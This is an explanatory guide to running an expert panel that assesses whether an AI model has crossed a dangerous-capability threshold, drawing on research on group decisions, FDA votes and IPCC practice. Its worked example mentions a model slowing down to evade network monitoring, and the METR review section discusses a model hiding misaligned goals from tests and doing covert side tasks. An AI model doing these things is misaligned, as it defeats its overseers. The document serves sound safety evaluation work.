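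Disagreement can also bring out more facts. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose the best of four pilots, with the facts split among the members. When all three students began with the same wrong favourite, 2 of 28 groups found the best pilot. When they began with different favourites, all of them wrong, 12 of 46 did. When one member already favoured the best pilot, 26 of 42 did. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, against 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed.

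The student president experiment described earlier found no such benefit, but it tried to create disagreement by giving members different fact sheets, which only partly worked. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked people for their preferences before forming the groups, so theirs is the better test.

### Calling on the right member

For each disagreement, the chair checks the panel's list of who holds what evidence and calls on the member with a relevant fact. *Collaborative medical decision making* (Christensen and Larson, 1993) argues that people's awareness of what their colleagues know strongly affects which information gets discussed. The chair could use that awareness by asking the test engineer how many of the failed runs ended in a crash, instead of asking whether anyone has anything to add.

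The leaders in Larson's medical teams did some of this work without being told to. They repeated more case information than their colleagues, and as the discussion went on, they steadily more often repeated facts that only one doctor had known. In a second paper with the same main title, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) report that leaders also asked more questions. Teams diagnosed more accurately when they mentioned more of the facts that only one doctor held, but repeating facts affected the bias of the diagnoses, not their accuracy. The chair's first job is therefore to get members to mention what only they know. Repeating a fact may help members remember it, but a chair who repeats only the facts on one side can bias the panel.

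Speaking order also matters, but the best order is less clear. Expert committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to vote on drugs one member at a time. Newham and Midjord (2020), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that 9% of those votes went against the expert's own assessment because of earlier votes. Temporary members were more likely than standing members to follow others, and all nine members of the example panel are temporary. But *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of one FDA device panel, found that members assigned to speak later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once.

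The two results can both be true. Newham and Midjord estimate how often experts abandoned their own view, while the seating study counts who ended up in the minority at meetings that split. Some late speakers may have given in to the majority while others found more to object to.

In 2007 the FDA told its committees to vote simultaneously. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, compares 563 meetings before and after the change. Unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. Speaking time became more equal, and the share of questions that members addressed to each other by name rose from 8% to 10%. Chan and Markou think this happened because members could no longer see their colleagues' votes before casting their own, so they had to find out what those colleagues thought before the vote.

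The recommendations may also have improved. The FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew 6 of 70 drugs recommended and approved under the old system, and 5 of 145 under the new one. These counts are small, problems with the newer drugs have had less time to emerge, and no committee kept the old system for comparison. The example panel's chair can easily copy the useful part by starting each item with a different member, asking the best-known expert to speak late, and having everyone write down revised numbers before anyone says one aloud.

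### Answers, agreement and closing

The chair keeps the developer's answers separate from the panel's discussion. On day 10, one of the developer's engineers joins for the first 15 minutes, answers the questions the staff sent the night before, and leaves. This copies the open and closed sessions of a clinical trial's monitoring committee. If the engineer stayed, members might soften their criticism, and the developer would learn which member was closest to changing sides. The facilitator reads the answers back before the engineer leaves, so that the panel doesn't argue later about what the engineer meant.

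To test for agreement, the chair reads out one sentence and asks each member to send the facilitator "agree", "disagree" or "not sure". The sentence has to be specific enough to be wrong, so that members have a reason to object. An example is "With five attempts and better tools, the model would probably solve more than 20 tasks". If the chair instead asks "Are we broadly comfortable with claim 3?", members may agree while having different things in mind.

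The chair can close an item without agreement by recording what the members accept, what they still dispute, and who will check which fact by when. If nobody can name a fact or argument that might change anyone's mind, further discussion is unlikely to help, and the panel can include the disagreement in the report as a written dissent.

### Devil's advocates

If all nine members agree on a claim, the chair may want to assign a devil's advocate to argue against it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that this technique improves group decisions. In other experiments, it worked less well than having a member who really disagreed.

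Some of the clearest evidence on devil's advocates comes from experiments that kept the arguments identical and varied whether the dissenter believed them. In one, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people considered a compensation case and read arguments that they believed came from other participants. Most of these favoured low compensation. Some participants also read an argument for high compensation from a person who either believed it or had been asked to play devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, note that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly strengthened the views people already held. In their own experiment, sincere disagreement led to better solutions than role-play did. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision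 Making*, Nemeth explains this partly by saying that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. People tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Groups with a minority that really disagreed resisted this tendency better than groups that used a devil's advocate.

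These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the baselines differ. A devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still be worse than a real opponent. On the example panel, the members at 5% and 60% already disagree, so the chair doesn't need to assign anyone to oppose either view. But all nine think that claim 2, about running the right tests on the right version, is probably true. So the chair asks the member who rated it lowest to make the best case against it, because that member has at least some real doubts.

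### Two facilitators with different results

A facilitator helps a group work through a question without offering an opinion on the answer. Two experiments with AI facilitators are useful here because they used large samples and recorded every message. Both gave groups a hidden profile to solve in a live text chat.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 281 groups of five to have no facilitator, a single message asking them to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of those with no facilitator. The AI addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. But the human facilitators were ordinary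 participants, so the study provides little evidence about trained ones.

The extra facts did not improve the decisions. Groups chose the best option 23% of the time with the AI, 30% with a human and 31% with neither, and these differences could easily be due to chance. If the groups with the AI had simply counted the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best option.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues had more success with 138 groups of three in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026). Their AI facilitator, which didn't know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for another option when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. All three members chose the best candidate in 57% of groups with the facilitator and 33% of groups without it.

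The starting positions may explain much of the difference. Alsobay and colleagues gave all five members facts that favoured the same wrong city, so new facts had to overcome a shared preference. In the later experiment, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, which gave the group a reason to keep talking. The later facilitator also challenged early agreement and sent a message only when it judged that one would help, while the earlier one sent a message every 90 seconds. The later groups were also smaller and could earn a bonus for a correct unanimous choice, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

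A chair should check whether members have taken a new fact into account. After the test engineer explains the crashes, for example, the chair can ask each member whether the explanation changes their rating of claim 3, and why. The example panel uses a human facilitator for this, because an AI facilitator would have to read the confidential evidence and might come from the developer or one of its competitors.

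### Chairing in writing

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, so rules for a discussion lasting many days are partly guesswork. Since members read and reply at different times, the chair has to rely more on rules set in advance.

Each of the five claims and the sixth question has its own thread. A thread opens with the exact claim, followed by links to the evidence and the names of the members who lead on it. The facilitator moves stray comments to the right thread and leaves a note where they were. Every question includes the name of the person who should answer it and a deadline for the reply. Unless members meet these deadlines, the chair may have as little discussion to moderate as Canada's virtual chairs did.

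At the end of days 4, 6 and 9, the staff post a summary of at most 200 words in each active thread. It covers what both sides accept, what they dispute and which questions are still open. Members can correct the account of their own position until noon the next day.

The summaries leave out running averages. Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff (1991), in *Group Decision Support*, had 24 groups of five professionals and managers rank items in computer conferences. Groups that elected a discussion leader reached more agreement. Groups that periodically saw tables of their average rankings were less likely to improve on their best member's answer from before the discussion. Delphi and IDEA also show people each other's numbers, but between rounds of estimates. Repeatedly showing averages during a discussion may encourage people to move towards the average instead of answering objections.

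When a member goes quiet, the facilitator first checks privately for a practical cause, such as the intrusion specialist's missing email alerts. If there is none, the chair asks a specific question in the thread, where everyone can see it. Córdova and colleagues compared private and public messages and found the same accuracy with both, but participants preferred the public ones. Some disliked knowing that the facilitator was sending members different messages.

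A thread moves to a call when each side has replied twice without adding a fact or narrowing the dispute, or when someone has missed two deadlines in a row. The rule is automatic, so nobody can accuse the chair of cutting off a losing argument. The call lasts at most 20 minutes, and any member may join. The facilitator posts a note in the thread the same day.

### Who does the work

One person can't easily follow a technical argument, watch the clock, notice who has gone quiet and take accurate notes all at once. A panel can divide this work in several ways, and the comparison below rests mainly on reasoning about a panel like this one.

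| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One chair | Quick decisions, and everyone knows who is responsible | Too much work, and few checks on the chair's influence |
| Co-chairs from different institutions | Each can question the other's choices, and one can replace the other | They must agree before acting, which costs time on a short review |
| Rotating chair | No single member or institution controls the agenda | Each new chair has to learn the job, and unfinished points get lost at the handover |
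| Chair with a facilitator and a rapporteur | The person who judges the argument doesn't also control the notes | Needs two more people, and their tasks can overlap |

Co-chairs make more sense for a standing panel or a review involving rival governments, where members may not accept a chair from the other side. A rotating chair could work for a monthly committee. The example panel lasts only 15 days, and either arrangement would take up too much of that time.

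The panel splits the work among a chair, a facilitator and a rapporteur. This costs nothing extra because the facilitator and rapporteur are already full-time staff. The chair sets the order of business, asks the technical questions and checks whether the panelists agree. The facilitator keeps time, runs the threads and calls on people who haven't spoken. The rapporteur writes up the discussion, including the summaries and the first draft of the report. Neither staff member rates the claims. They may not notice when a technical answer misses the point, so the chair has to listen for that.

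### When the chair steers the result

A chair with this much control could have too much influence on the panel's judgments. Arthur Burns chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1970s, and Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that his views on interest rates carried about as much weight as those of all the other committee members combined. If the example panel's chair had that much influence, the nine members would be equivalent to only about 3.6 independent judges, even if they all made independent errors. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that groups with a directive leader searched more one-sidedly for information that supported their existing preference. In the US grant panels described earlier, one remark from a chair about the meaning of a score swayed three reviewers.

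A weak chair doesn't prevent one person from steering the panel, because other members can steer it too. *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* cites earlier research showing that minority opinions have little influence in groups without a leader. Members of Australian grant panels suggested in *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'* (Coveney, Herbert and colleagues, 2017) that one person could decide an application's fate with a carefully crafted sentence. A chair can protect the other members by making the most forceful one wait to speak.

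It is therefore better to limit the chair's control over the conclusion than over the procedure. The staff already have the chair's day 7 form on file, so they can see whether the panel has drifted towards the chair's number. Any two members can add an item to the agenda, and the chair can't edit the rapporteur's summaries. If the chair wants to argue for a view, the safety-case specialist chairs until that item is closed. The chair must also be willing to be overruled. Mervyn King, as governor of the Bank of England, let the other members of its interest-rate committee outvote him, partly to show that they could.

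### Discussing the gap between 5% and 60%

On day 10, the chair sets aside 40 minutes for the widest disagreement. The panel normally keeps members' numbers anonymous, but the network defender and the elicitation specialist have agreed to let the staff attach their names to theirs. The chair has prepared these questions.

| Minutes | What the chair says |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | "You both expect the model to solve more than 20 tasks, but one of you is at 5% and the other at 60%. We need to find out what else you disagree about." |
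| 3–10 | "Please each explain the other's argument until they say you have it right." |
| 10–17 | "At what moment would the model cross our threshold, and what could stop it before then?" |
| 17–24 | "Transcript analyst, what do you know about how quickly it works? Intrusion specialist, what would slow it down on a real network?" |
| 24–31 | "What finding would change your number, and by roughly how much?" |
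| 31–36 | "Would someone who hasn't spoken tell us what both of them have missed?" |
| 36–40 | "Here is the disagreement in one sentence. Is it fair to your view?" |

The third question exposes the misunderstanding described earlier. The defender concedes that removing the model after a takeover is too late, but expects staff to react before then in most attempts.

The intrusion specialist then points out that the test network had no alarms, which neither of the other two had considered. The model therefore didn't need to avoid detection. On a monitored network it might have to slow down to do so, and its times in the transcripts would then be too short.

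The defender, when asked what would change their estimate, says they would move to 30% if the model usually finished in less time than monitoring teams take to respond, even allowing for it working more slowly to avoid notice. The elicitation specialist would drop to 25% if the teams were usually faster than the model. These are rough guesses, but both members have committed to them before seeing the times.

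The statistician, who hasn't spoken until now, points out that the threshold requires success in only one attempt in ten, so the model could cross it even if staff stopped most attempts. The defender had been thinking about a typical attempt and asks for time to reconsider, and the chair doesn't press for a new number.

The rapporteur reads out the question still in dispute: "In at least one attempt in ten, would the model take over an administrator's account before staff stopped it?" Both members accept the wording. The transcript analyst and the defender will look up the times, and the intrusion specialist will estimate how much slower a cautious intruder would be. The chair moves on to the next item.

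## Reaching a conclusion and recording disagreement

On day 12, the nine members have to turn their judgements into a conclusion that other people can use. Suppose the checks after the day 10 meeting change nobody's mind, so their probabilities that the model has crossed the threshold are still 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 45 and 60%. The panel could reach opposite verdicts from these numbers, depending on what the chair asks the members to vote on.

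### How the question decides the vote

If the chair asks whether the model has more likely than not crossed the threshold, only the elicitation specialist, who puts the probability at 60%, says yes. The vote is 8 to 1 against, and the developer can announce that the panel overwhelmingly agrees with it.

The chair could instead ask whether the developer should take its extra precautions. The answer then depends on the cost of two possible mistakes. In a false alarm, the developer takes precautions it didn't need. In a miss, the model has the dangerous ability and the developer does nothing. Suppose the probability of a crossed threshold is p, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs k. The expected cost is 1 − p with precautions and pk without them. Precautions are the cheaper choice when pk is larger than 1 − p, which is the same as

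p > 1/(1 + k).

If a miss is seven times as harmful as a false alarm, precautions are justified when the estimated probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5%. Six members' estimates are above that figure and three are below it, so the panel votes 6 to 3 for precautions without anyone changing their view of the model.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Precaution is due above | Vote on precautions |
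|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 1 to 8 |
| 3 times | 25% | 3 to 6 |
| 5 times | 16.7% | 5 to 4 |
| 7 times | 12.5% | 6 to 3 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 9 to 0 |

The harm attributed to a miss includes only what the precautions would have prevented. If they would prevent half the harm from a miss, the ratio of 7 falls to 3.5, the cutoff rises to 22%, and the panel votes 6 to 3 against the precautions.

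A statistician or a transcript analyst has no special knowledge of how to weigh a delayed product against a break-in at a hospital. Whoever is accountable for the decision, such as the developer or a regulator, should make that choice. The panel should therefore record its estimates of fact separately from any choice about how to weigh the consequences, and the convener should say on day 1 which of the two it wants. The example panel's task is to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, so its report gives the nine probabilities and the table above, and leaves readers to choose a row.

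A convener who also wants a recommendation on precautions should set the cost ratio before day 7. Once members know the median is 20%, they can get a majority for precautions by arguing for any ratio above 4, or prevent one by arguing for a lower ratio. The form should also have a separate line for concerns about consequences. Otherwise, a member who believes the probability is 15% but dreads a miss may write 30%, and nobody will be able to tell how much of that number reflects dread.

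Voting on the developer's five claims one at a time can mislead too. Suppose each of the nine members rejects exactly one claim, and no more than two reject the same claim. Every claim then passes by at least 7 to 2, although all nine members think the argument as a whole fails. The panel needs to judge the whole argument as well as its parts.

### Four ways to state the result

| Rule | What it tells the reader | How someone can manipulate it | When it stalls |
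|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Every member can accept the wording | Hold out until the others give in, or make the wording too vague to reject | When one member refuses |
| Majority vote | Which answer has more support, but not how sure anyone is | Choose the question or the moment to vote | On a tie, or when abstentions leave no majority |
| Supermajority, such as two-thirds | The result doesn't depend on one or two people | Choose which answer stands if the vote fails | When neither side has six of the nine votes |
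| Published distribution of estimates | How sure the members are and how far apart | Exaggerate an estimate, or quote only one end of the range afterwards | Only if members don't return their forms, but it may leave the reader without a verdict |

A supermajority rule is easy to manipulate because few people pay attention to the default outcome. When a miss is considered five times as bad as a false alarm, the panel splits 5 to 4 for precautions. With the same members and votes, the developer can carry on if the terms require six votes to recommend precautions, but has to take precautions if the terms require six votes to accept that they are unnecessary.

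Requiring more members to agree also changes how sure the panel must be before it recommends precautions. If all nine members apply the same cutoff, a simple majority backs precautions when the fifth-highest estimate, 20%, is above it. A two-thirds majority depends on the sixth-highest, 15%, and unanimity on the lowest, 5%. For the panel to recommend precautions, a miss would have to be more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm under a simple majority, 5.7 times under a two-thirds majority and 19 times under unanimity. A convener who requires unanimity because it seems rigorous may therefore end up with a panel that almost never recommends precautions.

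The example panel publishes all nine numbers, as planned, with the median as the headline. It uses consensus only for statements of fact that all nine members accept, for example that better tools and repeated attempts would probably take the model past 20 tasks. With this combination, one stubborn member can't stall the panel, and readers get more information than a vote would give them.

### Voting on drugs

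The FDA has much more experience with expert votes than any AI body. In August 2007, its committees switched from voting one at a time to voting simultaneously, and since then members have explained their votes only after the count.

The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) rejects secret ballots because the public should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Someone reads out the names and votes soon after the count. The guidance says the question should have few qualifiers, no double negatives and no hint of the preferred answer. Members can ask what it means before the vote but not during it, since a late clarification could leave them answering different questions. If the wording still causes problems, the chair can reword the question and hold a second vote.

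The FDA made the change mainly to stop later voters from following earlier ones. Newham and Midjord, who estimate that 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, also estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Most of those experts evidently didn't do so, because the earlier votes matched their own view or weren't lopsided enough to sway them.

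*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* puts more weight on the discussion before the vote. After adjusting for differences between products and committees, the researchers estimate that the chance of a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 32%, a smaller drop than in the raw figures. Slightly more than half of that drop was associated with discussions that covered a wider range of topics, as measured from the words in the transcripts. The rest, which would include any effect of herding, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This doesn't rule out herding, and neither study could observe members' private views. Simultaneous voting is supported whether the drop came from less herding or broader discussion.

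Besides the fall in later drug withdrawals, another sign that the committees' advice improved was that fewer drugs later needed a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label. Among drugs approved without one, 14 of 43 later needed it under the old system and 6 of 68 under the new. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the shorter time that newer drugs had been on sale. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they didn't achieve the improvement by rejecting more drugs. However, other FDA rules also changed in the same period, including limits on conflicts of interest.

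Full discussion is still worthwhile when panel members vote simultaneously. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used meeting transcripts and a model of how members learn from each other to estimate that deliberation makes FDA committees significantly more accurate.

### Whether to vote at all

Some FDA leaders have since wanted fewer votes. *What we heard at FDA’s listening session on Advisory Committee processes* (DiAngelo, 2024) reports that Robert Califf, then the commissioner, said in April 2023 that he wanted more committees "but less voting". Califf thought people reacted too strongly to votes that don't bind the agency, when its staff mainly needed to hear the reasoning. But he didn't want to abolish votes altogether. Two months earlier, he had said there was still a place for "gladiator-style" meetings when the data are unclear and the agency has to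 decide (Pink Sheet, *US FDA Advisory Committees’ Future*, 2023).

Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer centre, defended advisory committee votes because reviewers need a clear answer. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Comments about Optimizing FDA's Use of and Processes for Advisory Committees* (2024) that without a vote, the agency or the manufacturer could more easily spin the discussion. In a survey of 400 current and former committee members, 95% wanted to keep votes, BioPharma Dive reported, although people who have a vote are unlikely to want to give it up. The consultancy that ran the survey also has clients who appear before the committees.

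Advisory committee votes seem to influence the FDA's decisions. The agency has followed about 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones, according to figures cited in the voting study. Unanimous cases are probably easier, so unanimity may not explain the whole difference. In 2025 the agency went against its committees in three of seven cases, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It then held no committee meeting on a drug application until 30 April 2026.

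At that meeting, a committee voted 6 to 3 against a use of the breast cancer drug camizestrant. The question was whether the drug had shown a clinically meaningful benefit. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, told McKenzie in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that members became fixated on whether patients lived longer, which the trial was not large enough to establish. Singh would have voted yes, so this account is not neutral, but it illustrates how members can answer a different question from the one they were asked, even when the wording is clear.

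The FDA has not abandoned votes. On 30 September 2026, it announced a nationwide search for voting members to fill vacancies on its committees (FDA, 2026). An AI panel has few enough members to publish both their votes and their reasons. The example panel asks each member to write one sentence beside their final probability, naming the evidence that mattered most. This gives the developer the reasoning Califf wanted, and the numbers make that reasoning harder to misrepresent.

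### How the climate panel states its confidence

Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, meet repeatedly and try to reach a reasoned agreement instead of voting (Bommasani, 2025). When they can't agree, a report can describe competing interpretations and attach dissenters' comments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recommends that a leading AI research conference learn from the IPCC.

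The IPCC also gives fixed meanings to words such as "likely". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes two scales. To state their confidence in a finding, report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. These levels don't correspond to probabilities. If they can quantify the uncertainty, they can use the likelihood scale instead. The last column below places each of the nine panel members in the narrowest band that fits.

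| IPCC term | Probability | Members of the example panel |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 0 |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 0 |
| Likely | 66–100% | 0 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 2 |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 4 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 3 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 0 |

On this scale, the median of 20% means that a crossed threshold is "unlikely". But "unlikely" covers probabilities both above and below a cutoff of 12.5%, so a reader who sees only the word can't tell whether precautions are due. The guidance recommends giving a range or a full distribution when authors have enough information, and that is better for an AI panel too. *Confident, likely, or both?* also notes criticism that IPCC authors have applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

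Other parts of the guidance are easier to copy. Authors should give a "traceable account" of how the evidence led to each finding. They should consider stating a probability both ways, because a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold sounds more alarming than an 80% chance that it has not. They also shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, so a panel member with no idea should say so instead of writing 50%.

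### What consensus can hide

In 2007 the IPCC's summary for policymakers projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range excluded rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets because existing models could not represent them well. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* quotes critics who point out that the top of the range was also lower than in the IPCC's previous report.

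Those critics were Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, who argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the drive for consensus had focused attention on expected outcomes at the expense of extreme ones. They compared the sea-level range with early projections of damage to the ozone layer. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions and left them out of nearly all models until the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made them reconsider.

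The IPCC's defenders replied that the summary had warned in words that the range did not include the full effect of ice flow and that larger values were possible. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that readers notice a number in a prominent table but often ignore the qualifications, and that people frequently cited the 59 cm maximum with no caveat. The summary did contain the warnings, but the critics had the better argument about how people would read it. It is less clear that consensus was to blame for leaving out a number for the full effect of ice flow. The summary's stated reason was that the published research offered no basis for one.

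The 2010 guidance encourages authors to describe the tails, the unlikely outcomes at either end of a range, and to quantify them where possible. For the example panel, the most important tail is the two members' estimates of 45% and 60%. If the nine members had negotiated a single sentence, it would probably have called it "unlikely" that the model had crossed the threshold, and those two estimates would have gone in an appendix. Printing all nine estimates on the first page avoids this.

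### Rules for written dissents

Members also need the right to publish a dissent, because a list of numbers doesn't show why someone disagrees. None of the studies above tested rules for dissents, so the rules here rest on a judgement about what nine people can manage in the last four days of a review.

Any member may dissent, alone or with others, from the conclusion or from the panel's finding on a single claim. A member who accepts the conclusion for different reasons may write a separate statement under the same rules. The staff and the outside adviser can't dissent because they don't record final judgements, but their objections stay in the question log.

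A dissent can run to 600 words, plus references to the evidence file, which is enough for one serious argument but not for a rival report. The dissenter also writes a summary of up to 50 words, which appears on the first page next to the headline number. The sea-level dispute is a good reason to put the summary there rather than at the back.

Deadlines have to be tight. The IPCC (2026) gave outside experts more than seven weeks to review the first draft of its next report on the physical science of climate change. On the example panel, by contrast, members give notice of a dissent by the end of day 12 and submit the text by noon on day 13, so that the developer can check the facts in the dissent and the main report together. The developer may request redactions to the dissent only on the grounds that apply to the rest of the report.

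The staff send everyone the proposed conclusion on day 12 so that anyone who wants to dissent has a fair chance to read it first. If the majority changes the conclusion in response to a dissent, the dissenter has until 3 p.m. on day 14 to revise or withdraw the dissent. The majority may add a reply of up to 200 words but can't edit the dissent. The dissenter sees the reply before the text closes at 5 p.m., and after that the staff can make only agreed redactions.

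The hardest issue is whether to name dissenters. A named dissent lets readers consider the writer's expertise and interests, which is why the FDA makes votes public. But an evaluator whose employer depends on the developer for access to models may keep quiet if dissents must be signed. The example panel lets dissenters choose whether to sign. An unsigned dissent states how many members support it and what kind of expertise they have, and the developer sees all dissents without names until publication. Readers may still recognise the writer from the argument. If every dissent is signed, readers can also work out who agreed with the conclusion, so members should know this before they join.

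### Abstentions, quorum and a missed deadline

Abstentions made up only 2.5% of the votes in the FDA study, but one or two can decide the result on a small panel. Suppose four members vote yes, three vote no and two abstain. The motion passes if it needs a majority of the votes cast, but fails if it needs a majority of all nine members. The EU panel's rule for alerts requires a majority of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

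Members of the example panel may abstain on a claim if they have a conflict of interest, haven't been able to see the key evidence or lack the expertise to judge it. They must state which reason applies. They can't abstain only because they are unsure, since they can express doubt as a probability.

The quorum is seven members from at least four of the five institutions, which the panel could still reach if one institution's two members had to withdraw. But three members who expect to dislike the result could block it by not returning their final forms. To prevent this, if a member misses the day 12 deadline, the staff use that member's day 7 form, mark it as an earlier judgement and count the member towards the quorum.

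The panel also needs to settle in advance what happens if it can't agree on a conclusion. If the developer could treat deadlock as approval, it would have a reason to answer questions slowly, while a worried member would have a reason to hold out if deadlock automatically triggered precautions. Under the panel's terms, the report therefore comes out on day 15 whether or not members agree, with the facts everyone accepts, the nine probabilities and a statement from each side. Nobody may present a failure to agree as support for the developer's claim or as proof that the model has crossed the threshold.

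The convener can extend the deadline once, by up to five working days, if at least six members name a missing piece of evidence that could change their estimates. Wanting more discussion is not enough. The convener publicly announces the extension and the reason for it, without revealing confidential details.

The example panel doesn't need one. Eight members accept the sentence "The model has probably not crossed the threshold", with a median of 20% and a range of 5% to 60% printed directly below it. The elicitation specialist gives notice of a dissent, arguing that the panel relies too much on staff noticing the intruder in time. The network defender accepts the sentence but thinks 20% is too high, and asks for 200 words to explain why.

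## Keeping the record and publishing the result

By the end of day 12, the example panel has a conclusion, a dissent, and more than two weeks of questions, comments and ratings. Most readers will want only the first page of its report, but a year later a regulator or a later panel may want to know why eight members accepted the conclusion and one rejected it. By then, the nine members may remember the reasons differently.

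METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, is a useful model for recording exchanges between reviewers and a developer. It concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Because a single organisation wrote it, it doesn't show how to record disagreement among panel members.

### From draft to published review

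On 11 February, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of its risk report, with the proposed redactions marked. They discussed it in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document. METR asked about more than two dozen points, some of which took several messages to settle. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March. The next day, METR submitted a review of each version for Anthropic to check before publication. The exchange took about as long as the example panel's 15 working days.

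METR rated 15 claims on three scales. "Adequacy of information" covers whether the report explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that Anthropic could easily fill. "Analytical rigour" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. "Agreement" covers whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from any source. METR also rated the severity of each of its objections.

| Severity | Meaning |
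|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion |
| Significant | Adds real uncertainty about a claim, but doesn't affect the main conclusion |
| Critical | Likely to affect the main conclusion |

In March, METR found no critical problems, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind 7 of the 15 claims. It still agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the claims, and was uncertain about the other, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developer did not intend) from Anthropic's tests. If METR had used a single scale to rate both a claim and its argument, a sound claim with a poor argument might have got the same middling score as a doubtful claim with a good one.

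The review also records why some ratings changed. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR at first had a significant objection to how little the report revealed about the scan. METR reduced the objection to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results and described a human check of the 4% of environments where the scan had failed. In another exchange, Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

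Readers can't check these private answers, but METR marks where it relied on them. A panel should do the same, because when an objection disappears without explanation, it looks as if the developer talked the reviewers into dropping it.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto its publication. The only change was that METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have noticed if no review appeared. But reviewers who know that a developer can block publication may soften a criticism before anyone asks them to, and the record would not show it. The example panel's terms allow redactions but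 no veto.

### Why METR published two versions

The February version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found significant issues with the reasoning behind Anthropic's first claim, that its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR objected that the argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although such goals could also come from other stages of training. In March, METR dropped that objection and rated the reasoning sufficient.

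Both versions end with a list of the issues that METR removed between the two versions. Two were significant, six were minor, and one had already been settled in private correspondence. The list reprints each objection, so readers can see how much the review improved the final report. If METR had published only the March version, Anthropic would have got credit for an argument that METR had helped to fix.

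The list mostly doesn't explain what Anthropic changed to meet each objection. METR also said it had altered the text of a few other issues, but didn't list those alterations. In February, for example, it wrote that the changes in scale and training since the previous model "are significant enough" that the earlier model's good behaviour offers little assurance. In March, it wrote that they are "plausibly significant enough". Readers can find this change only by comparing the two documents. A panel can avoid the problem by publishing a change log that gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change.

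Another weakness of the March version, which METR could do little about, was that it covered a document Anthropic had not yet published. METR (2026) therefore promised a further review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. The example panel could make the same promise, but only if someone is available to do that review after day 15.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument

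In May, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. METR agreed, but found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish this.

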